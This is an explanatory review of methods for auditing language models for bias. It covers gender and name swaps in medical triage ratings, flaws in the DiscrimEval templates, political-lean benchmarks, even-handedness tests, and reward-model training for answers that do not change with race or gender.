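| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) | 1.7 points | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) | 4.4 points | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | 0.5 points | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) | −0.5 points | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) | −1.8 points | 63.5% |

Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate, but DeepSeek had the strongest bias in one direction. The ratio can also mislead. Nemotron's ratio of 0.92 is closer to equality than Gemini's 1.34, but their net biases are about the same size, one against men and the other against women. Nemotron's ratio is close to 1 because thousands of its flips cancelled out.

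Young and Matthews attributed flip rates below 5% to random variation and concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender. They measured random variation directly only for Gemini, which changed 2 of 499 ratings when they repeated the same prompts. The last column gives a rough estimate for the other models. In their printed example, removing the identity leaves both versions of a patient with identical text, so any flips must come from random variation. On this estimate, random variation in DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron is well above 5% and about as large as the effect of the gender swap, or larger. The estimate is imperfect because removing a patient's age may make more cases borderline.

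Comparing flip rates alone would have missed the gender bias in DeepSeek's ratings. The model changed 12.0% of its ratings when the gender changed and 11.9% when the text was apparently identical. But the first set of changes went against women about twice as often as against men, while the second split evenly, with a ratio of 1.00.

The overall ratios also don't show differences between patients. Among chest-pain cases, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. GPT-4.1 Nano's ratio was close to 1 overall, but it was 0.80 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 1.68 for those aged 65 or over.

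A common check on whole groups also missed DeepSeek's bias. Among patients DeepSeek gave the same rating, the hospital had admitted women and men at rates that differed by at most 1.3 points.

### Separating the name from the gender

Young and Matthews repeated the test on two models with smaller changes, comparing each new rating with the model's rating of the original description.

| Change | Gemini 3 Flash: flip rate, ratio | DeepSeek-V3.1: flip rate, ratio |
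|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 11.7%, 1.34 | 12.0%, 2.15 |
| Gender only | 19.2%, 1.00 | 11.0%, 1.57 |
| Name only, same gender and race | 18.5%, 0.82 | 9.9%, 1.02 |
| Name and gender removed, age kept | 18.0%, 0.95 | 12.9%, 1.25 |

Replacing "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", another name from the same group, changed almost as many of DeepSeek's ratings as changing the gender did. But the rating changes from the name swap were balanced, while those from the gender swap went mostly against women. The gender words therefore seem to account for much of DeepSeek's bias.

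Gemini's results are harder to interpret. Young and Matthews suggest that its bias arises only from the combination of name and gender, and that a matching name makes its ratings more stable. However, they tested the three smaller changes on Gemini through a different hosting service from the main test. All three gave similar flip rates, 18% to 19%, which suggests that switching services altered many of the ratings. They can't rule this out with their repeat test because it used only one service.

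They also conclude that age accounts for part of DeepSeek's bias, since the ratio was 1.25 when they kept the age and 1.00 when they removed it. This doesn't follow, because both versions of a patient have the same age, so age alone can't produce a difference between them. The 1.25 comes from comparing a description that includes the name and gender with one that doesn't, and the 1.00 from comparing two descriptions without either.

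Prompts meant to improve the ratings had mixed effects. An instruction to disregard demographics lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10, but left DeepSeek's at 2.12 and raised Mistral's flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3%. Asking Gemini to reason step by step brought its ratio to 1.00, but only because it gave 93% of patients the most urgent rating, and its agreement with the hospital's ratings fell almost to zero.

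### Names that carry more than a group

A first name can suggest a person's class, age and background as well as their race or gender. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked four models what its test names suggested, and all four identified the intended race every time. One model also labelled 93% of the names associated with Black people as lower-status, while a Qwen model labelled none of them that way. No model labelled a name associated with white people as lower-status. If a model treats "Keisha" worse than "Emily", the tester can't tell whether it responded to race, class or both.

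A name's age and popularity can also affect a model's answer. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between pairs of first names to complete a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were older, more popular, more associated with white people and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. Swapping a common name for a rare one could therefore change an answer even if both names suggest the same race.

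The way software splits a name into tokens can differ between groups. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) tests search systems with a list of names in which most of those that split into several tokens belong to the Asian, Black and Hispanic categories. Swapping one of these for a white-associated name can change the number of tokens as well as the race.

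Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any one name, but not of traits that most names in the group share. Stating the race directly avoids the associations that names carry, though it may give a different result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study of 14.8 million prompts in which Tonneau and colleagues signalled the same group in different ways. The resulting changes in output overlapped only partly, and the direction of the apparent bias could depend on the signal. A tester should therefore try several signals and report the results for each separately.

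### Templates that change other words

Some tests accidentally change more than the person's group. Christian and Mazor examined the 9,450 prompts in DiscrimEval, which a language model had written in versions for different races, genders and ages. They sorted the prompts into 1,890 sets that should have differed only in race, then removed the words for race and allowed for differences in grammar. The remaining text differed in 91.48% of the sets.

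Some of the differences could easily affect a decision. In a scenario about military recruitment, the prompts described 30-year-old Black, Asian and Hispanic men as "young" but white and Native American men of the same age as "not young". A scenario about a film award had no typing errors when the subject was a 30-year-old white man and five when the subject was a 30-year-old Native American woman. Pronouns changed partway through roughly a quarter of the prompts about women and 22% of those about men, but almost never in those about non-binary people.

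The test also treats "yes" as always good for the person, but one question asks whether to suspend the person's account permanently.

These faults also complicate the DiscrimEval results of Yang and colleagues, who matched the size of each paraphrase to the full difference between two prompts. Accidental differences in wording would therefore have led to larger paraphrases, which could have raised the baseline and made an effect of race harder to detect.

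Christian and Mazor removed five scenarios and wrote one template for each of the other 65, with blanks for race, gender and pronouns. Software filled in the blanks, so nothing else in the prompt could change. They tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B on the eight combinations of four races and two genders. GPT-4.1's token probabilities varied even between identical requests at temperature zero, so they averaged 50 requests for each prompt.

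Race and gender still affected both models' answers (p < 0.001), and both models tended to favour Black people. The templates rule out accidental differences in wording, and the analysis took the direction of the effects into account, which the DiscrimEval tests on Llama did not. The studies used different models, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

The templates also allowed a comparison between each answer and the model's answer to a version that mentioned neither race nor gender. For GPT-4.1, the log-odds differed by 3.85 on average. Telling the model to ignore race and gender reduced the average tilt between groups but increased this difference to 4.64. In a test that compares only the groups, the instruction would have looked like an improvement.

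### Cases where the group matters

Testers usually remove the obvious cases in which the group should affect the answer. Young and Matthews left out pregnancy and conditions such as prostate and ovarian complaints, and Yang and colleagues removed exam questions in which gender affected the diagnosis. Christian and Mazor stopped testing age because they couldn't separate unfair differences from justified ones, such as the US military not being legally allowed to enlist a 100-year-old.

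Other cases are harder to classify. A patient's sex and age affect how likely chest pain is to come from a heart attack, so a doctor might reasonably rate a man and a woman differently. But Young and Matthews also cite evidence that hospitals underestimate the urgency of women's heart attacks, and a model could have learned that habit from medical texts. DeepSeek's 91-to-10 split shows that gender affected its ratings of chest pain. A tester would need to know which patients turned out to be seriously ill before deciding how much of that effect is wrong.

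Data about real people can help testers judge whether a shift is bias when the group may legitimately matter. In the survey study, changing an employee to a manager shifted the models' answers by 0.49 of the human standard deviation, close to the difference of 0.46 between real managers and other staff. A tester who assumed that role should make no difference would have counted this realistic result as bias. For gender, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found no significant difference among the 263 real employees and concluded that the data didn't support the models' small shift of 0.06. But for a typical comparison, the sample could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 or more, so it can't show whether the models' shift is wrong.

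## Biases that rewording and group swaps do not reveal

A group swap detects a bias only if the bias depends on the words that the tester changes. If a model favours one political party in every answer, its answers to both versions of the prompt match and it passes the test. To find such biases, a tester has to compare the answers with outside data, such as voters' opinions or loan repayment records, or give the model a different kind of task.

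### A political lean that survives rewording

Early work on the political views of language models stressed how easily those views shift. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions. The answers place a respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The researchers gave the test to GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, two models from 2023, with ten wordings of the opening question.

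GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Changing the wording could shift either model's position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every wording. A tester who only counted changed answers would call GPT-3.5 unstable and miss this constant lean.

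Chatterjee (2026) found the same combination in *Navigating the digital spectrum* after running 300 versions of the test on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. Instructions, language and answer format all significantly affected the results, but most models still leaned left-libertarian on average. A 2024 study by Rozado, cited in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that the direction of the lean was consistent across questionnaires.

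The questionnaire has no neutral option, so most researchers instruct the model to pick a side. Without that instruction, three of the four GPT models that Röttger and colleagues tested never gave a valid answer. When GPT-3.5 and Mistral wrote free text instead, GPT-3.5's usual answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 propositions and Mistral's on 23, with no changes in the opposite direction. Most of these changes counted as moves to the right or toward libertarian views, but a tendency to agree in multiple-choice tests and disagree in free text could explain much of the shift.

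To test something closer to ordinary use, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, took 3,916 writing requests from real conversations and replaced the topic of each with a blank. They then combined these templates with 212 political issues. Eight models from late 2024 wrote texts for 1,000 of the templates, and Llama 3.1 70B rated each text on a five-point scale from wholly positive to wholly negative.

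Each model's texts got the same rating at least half the time on more than 70% of the issues. This figure includes issues on which the texts were usually neutral. GPT-4o-mini was usually positive on 67 issues, neutral on 69 and negative on 44, and had no majority rating on the other 32. The method may understate how often a model takes one side, because it counts "wholly positive" and "mostly positive" separately. An issue with 45% of texts in each of these two categories would have no majority rating, although 90% of the texts were positive.

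For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues compared the texts with the opinions of American voters on a polling website. They scored each group as the share in favour minus the share against. The models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters on 17 issues, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. But on the death penalty, the largest models from the four families scored about −0.5, while Democrats were almost evenly split at −0.04. The voters were volunteers, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

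Asking a second model would reveal little of this lean, because the models gave similar ratings. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between two models' ratings was at most 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. The clearest exceptions were two issues about Chinese politics, on which the Chinese model Qwen2.5 72B was less critical than the others.

A slant that English paraphrases do not reveal might show up when the prompt is translated. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models from five countries write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. They then measured where each neutral passage fell between the supporting and opposing ones. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did.

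### Equal help for opposing sides

AI companies now test for political bias with paired prompts, which make the same request from opposing political positions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. For example, the model might have to argue for a Democratic healthcare policy and then for a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies had similar depth, engagement and evidence.

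| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison isn't quite equal, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standard instructions, which include being even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any such instructions. Anthropic also used its own model as the main grader. When GPT-5 graded the replies instead, it agreed with Claude on 92% of the pairs. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since two graders who each passed a random 89.5% of pairs, the average score in the table, would agree 81% of the time.

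The largest disagreement was over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

A high score shows that a model helps both sides when asked, but not what it writes when nobody specifies a side. In the IssueBench tests, GPT-4o-mini usually complied on 167 of the 212 issues when told to write positive texts and on 197 when told to write negative ones, even though its default texts favoured one side on many of the issues. Still, the more often it wrote wholly positive texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote wholly negative ones on request (a correlation of −0.65).

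Companies still use such tests. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own testing found less political bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 again includes a section on even-handedness.

Testers can also hide a bias by discarding refusals. *Poli-Bias* (2026) describes a test that swaps the countries in legally equivalent conflicts. The Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of pairs, and the one with 397 billion did so in 14.2%. The other models did so in at most 2.8%. Leaving out refusals and rejected premises made both Qwen models look much more even-handed.

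### Stereotypes that appear for every group

A model can also use the same stereotypes about everyone. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had Qwen2.5 7B write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They varied the wording, the sampling settings and the kind of text, which gave 3,200 combinations. Across all the texts, the gaps between groups were small, at most six percentage points.

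Stereotype rates depended heavily on the kind of text. For every group, words from a list of stereotypes appeared in more than 5% of story continuations but less than 5% of human resources memos. A tester who looked only at differences between groups' rates could miss the problem in the stories.

A word count is a crude measure because some of the listed words may be common in stories about anyone. A tester could check this by running the same story prompts without mentioning a group.

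This result also shows why testers should use prompts like those the model will receive in practice. The memo prompts would suit an audit of office software, but they would make a story-writing service look less biased than it is. Realistic prompts don't always reveal more bias, since the memos showed less of it than the stories did.

### A rule that passes every swap

The lender's model in an earlier example marked down applicants by postcode. Suppose it approves 75% of applicants from the north of a city and 50% of those from the south, without using their group. Most of group A lives in the north and most of group B in the south.

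| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from the north | 800 | 300 |
| Applicants from the south | 200 | 700 |
| Approved in the north | 600 | 225 |
| Approved in the south | 100 | 350 |
| Total approved | 700 (70%) | 575 (57.5%) |

If a tester changes only the stated group, no decision changes. The flip rate, the signed difference and the Jensen–Shannon divergence are all zero, yet group A's approval rate is 12.5 percentage points higher. Changing the postcode would expose the rule, but the tester would first have to suspect that the postcode affects decisions.

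Many details in a prompt can indicate a person's group. Vladimirova and colleagues list names, hobbies and dialect among the cues that language models use to infer it. For example, "he be working late" means in African American English that he often works late. If a tester changes "Black" to "white" elsewhere in the prompt, that sentence still suggests that the person is Black.

Testing for dialect bias requires rewriting the text in another dialect. As with other group swaps, the test needs a matched paraphrase as a baseline. It also needs someone who knows both dialects, because a clumsy rewrite could change the meaning or produce sentences that no speaker would use.

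*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) states that models can look unbiased when a prompt names a group but show bias in indirect tasks, citing evidence that includes 2024 research on dialect by Hofmann and colleagues. It adds that efforts to remove explicit bias can strengthen indirect bias.

### Associations that direct questions do not show

A model asked whether women are worse leaders than men will usually answer "no", however the question is worded. Word-association tests look for bias less directly by adapting the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures with two keys. Researchers infer that people associate "Black" with unpleasantness if they respond faster when it shares a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones.

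A language model has no comparable reaction time, so Bai and colleagues used a different task in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). They gave the model two group labels and a list of words, and asked it to write one label after each word. For example, the labels might be the names John and Sara, and the list might include "professional", "baby" and "kitchen". According to *Could you be wrong* (2025), Bai and colleagues found that most current models passed direct tests of bias but still produced racist, sexist and other biased associations.

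A simple score for such a test is

score = (share of positive words given to group A) − (share of negative words given to group A)

If a model assigns eight of ten positive words and three of ten negative words to group A, the score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The maximum is 1, and a score of −1 means the opposite association. A model that writes the same label after every word scores 0, so a preference for one label doesn't look like a bias.

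The study of transgender bias tested seven models, and none showed bias when asked directly. In most results from the association task, however, the models paired positive words with "cisgender" and negative words with "transgender", whatever the language. Rewording the direct question would not have revealed this bias, because the models answered it acceptably each time.

It is less clear what the associations mean for people who use the models. The task forces the model to assign every word to one of the groups, just as the political questionnaire forces it to pick a side. A model may complete the list from patterns in its training text without making biased decisions about people. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have long debated what the human test measures, and that people's implicit and stated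 attitudes correlate only weakly. As its title indicates, letting a model reason first reduces some of these biases but not all.

Asking the model whether it could be wrong can also help. In *Could you be wrong*, ChatGPT responded to this question by immediately pointing out the bias in its own associations. The association test is a useful warning, but a tester who wants to know whether a model treats applicants or patients unfairly still has to test its decisions about them.

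### When the answers should differ

Unequal results don't always show that a model is biased. In the lending example, suppose 75% of applicants in the north and 50% in the south would repay a loan. The approval rates then match the risk. If instead 75% would repay in both places, the model is refusing many southern applicants without good reason. The group swap gives the same result in both cases, so the tester needs repayment data to tell them apart.

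Such data can be incomplete, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Some people would consider even an accurate rule unfair if past discrimination had made the south poorer.

The same problem arises in politics. Röttger and colleagues say that some consistent stances are desirable. Of their 212 issues, 25 concern crimes such as domestic violence or hateful ideologies such as white supremacy. They also can't tell why the models were closer to Democratic voters. A model might support same-sex marriage because its developers trained it to be fair and kind, even if they never trained it toward a party's views.

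Equal treatment can be a mistake on factual questions. Amayuelas and colleagues judged 14.5% of their pairs of opposing passages uneven. The uneven pairs were mainly about gender, immigration and climate change, and the unevenness went in the same direction for all the models. Some of the unevenness on climate change may be justified, because the evidence doesn't support every claim about it equally.

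A tester therefore has to choose a standard. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares a model's votes on real proposals with those of political parties. The comparison can show which parties a model resembles, but people still have to decide which position, if any, the model should take.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, made this choice explicit for race and gender. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was black or white, or female or male. GPT-5.6 Sol then sorted the pairs under a policy written with domain experts:

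| What the answers should do | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | 1,737 | Cooking instructions |
| Differ | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Either | 466 | Advice before a blind date |

A model that ignored race and gender would fail on the 379 pairs in the second row. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels involve contestable value judgements.

### Training for equal answers

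Developers often train a model with a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. Demir and colleagues tested whether one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was sensitive to race and gender by giving it identical answers and changing only the group in the prompt.

| | White compared with black | Male compared with female |
|---|---|---|
| How often the first prompt got the higher score | 69.0% | 73.8% |
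| Average difference in score | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Difference for answers written for the first group | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Difference for answers written for the second group | 0.153 | 0.088 |

The overall preference for white and male prompts doesn't by itself train a model to treat the groups differently. The training method, GRPO, compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so their ranking stays the same if they all get an extra 0.24 points.

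The last two rows show a more harmful effect, a bonus for matching the answer to the group in the prompt. Answers written for white people gained 0.331 points under the white prompt, while answers written for black people gained only 0.153. Half the difference, about 0.09 points, is the matching bonus. The equivalent bonus for gender is about 0.15. Training can therefore reward a model for tailoring its answers to race or gender even when neither matters.

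In one test, researchers started with a version of Qwen3 4B that had been trained only on prompts that didn't mention people, then trained it on pairs of prompts whose answers should stay the same. Ordinary GRPO made the model's answers more helpful but also increased the differences between groups.

They then tried four ways of limiting those differences. One makes the model's token probabilities similar under the two prompts. Another averages an answer's scores under both prompts. A third brings the average scores of the two sets of answers closer together, but a gap could arise only because the reward model prefers one prompt. The fourth method avoids this by scoring both sets under the same prompt:

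L = ½(A − B)² + ½(C − D)²

For a gender pair, A and B are average scores under the woman's prompt. A is for the answers written for the woman, and B is for the answers written for the man, after software changes words such as "he" to "she". C and D are the equivalent averages under the man's prompt. If A is 6.0 and B is 5.6, the first term is 0.08, which training is meant to reduce.

The fourth method got the best ratings for free-text answers, but the differences between groups still grew during training. At the start, answers written for a group scored almost the same as answers written for the other group and then converted. By the end, they scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher, a smaller gap than after ordinary GRPO. When trained on a mix of prompts that included some whose answers should differ by group, the fourth method did worse than ordinary GRPO on questions that required different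 treatment, and its gap between groups on DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions was just as large.

Multiple-choice tests missed much of the bias. Even the model trained with ordinary GRPO scored as less biased than the starting model on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about stereotypes. But its free-text answers got worse on all four criteria: the substance of the advice, assumptions about the person's abilities, tone, and unnecessary comments about race or gender.

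Similar token probabilities didn't guarantee similar advice either. After training with the first method, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the token probabilities was only 0.005. But the model still told a white person that race had no bearing on reaching a savings goal, while it advised a black person to use black-led institutions, churches and community programmes.

The free-text ratings are also uncertain. Three language models rated each answer without seeing the answer to the other prompt, so their ratings relied on predictions of how it might differ. Their agreement was only fair after correcting for chance, with a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement.

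Passing a swap test after this training mainly shows that the model has learned to ignore the kind of words that changed in training. The software swaps gendered words and the words "black" and "white", but it doesn't change names or dialect. The published DiscrimEval results also cover only prompts that state the group directly. A model could do well on those prompts and still treat "Keisha" differently from "Emily". If a model gives both people in a swapped pair the same biased advice, its answers match, so there is no difference for the training to correct.
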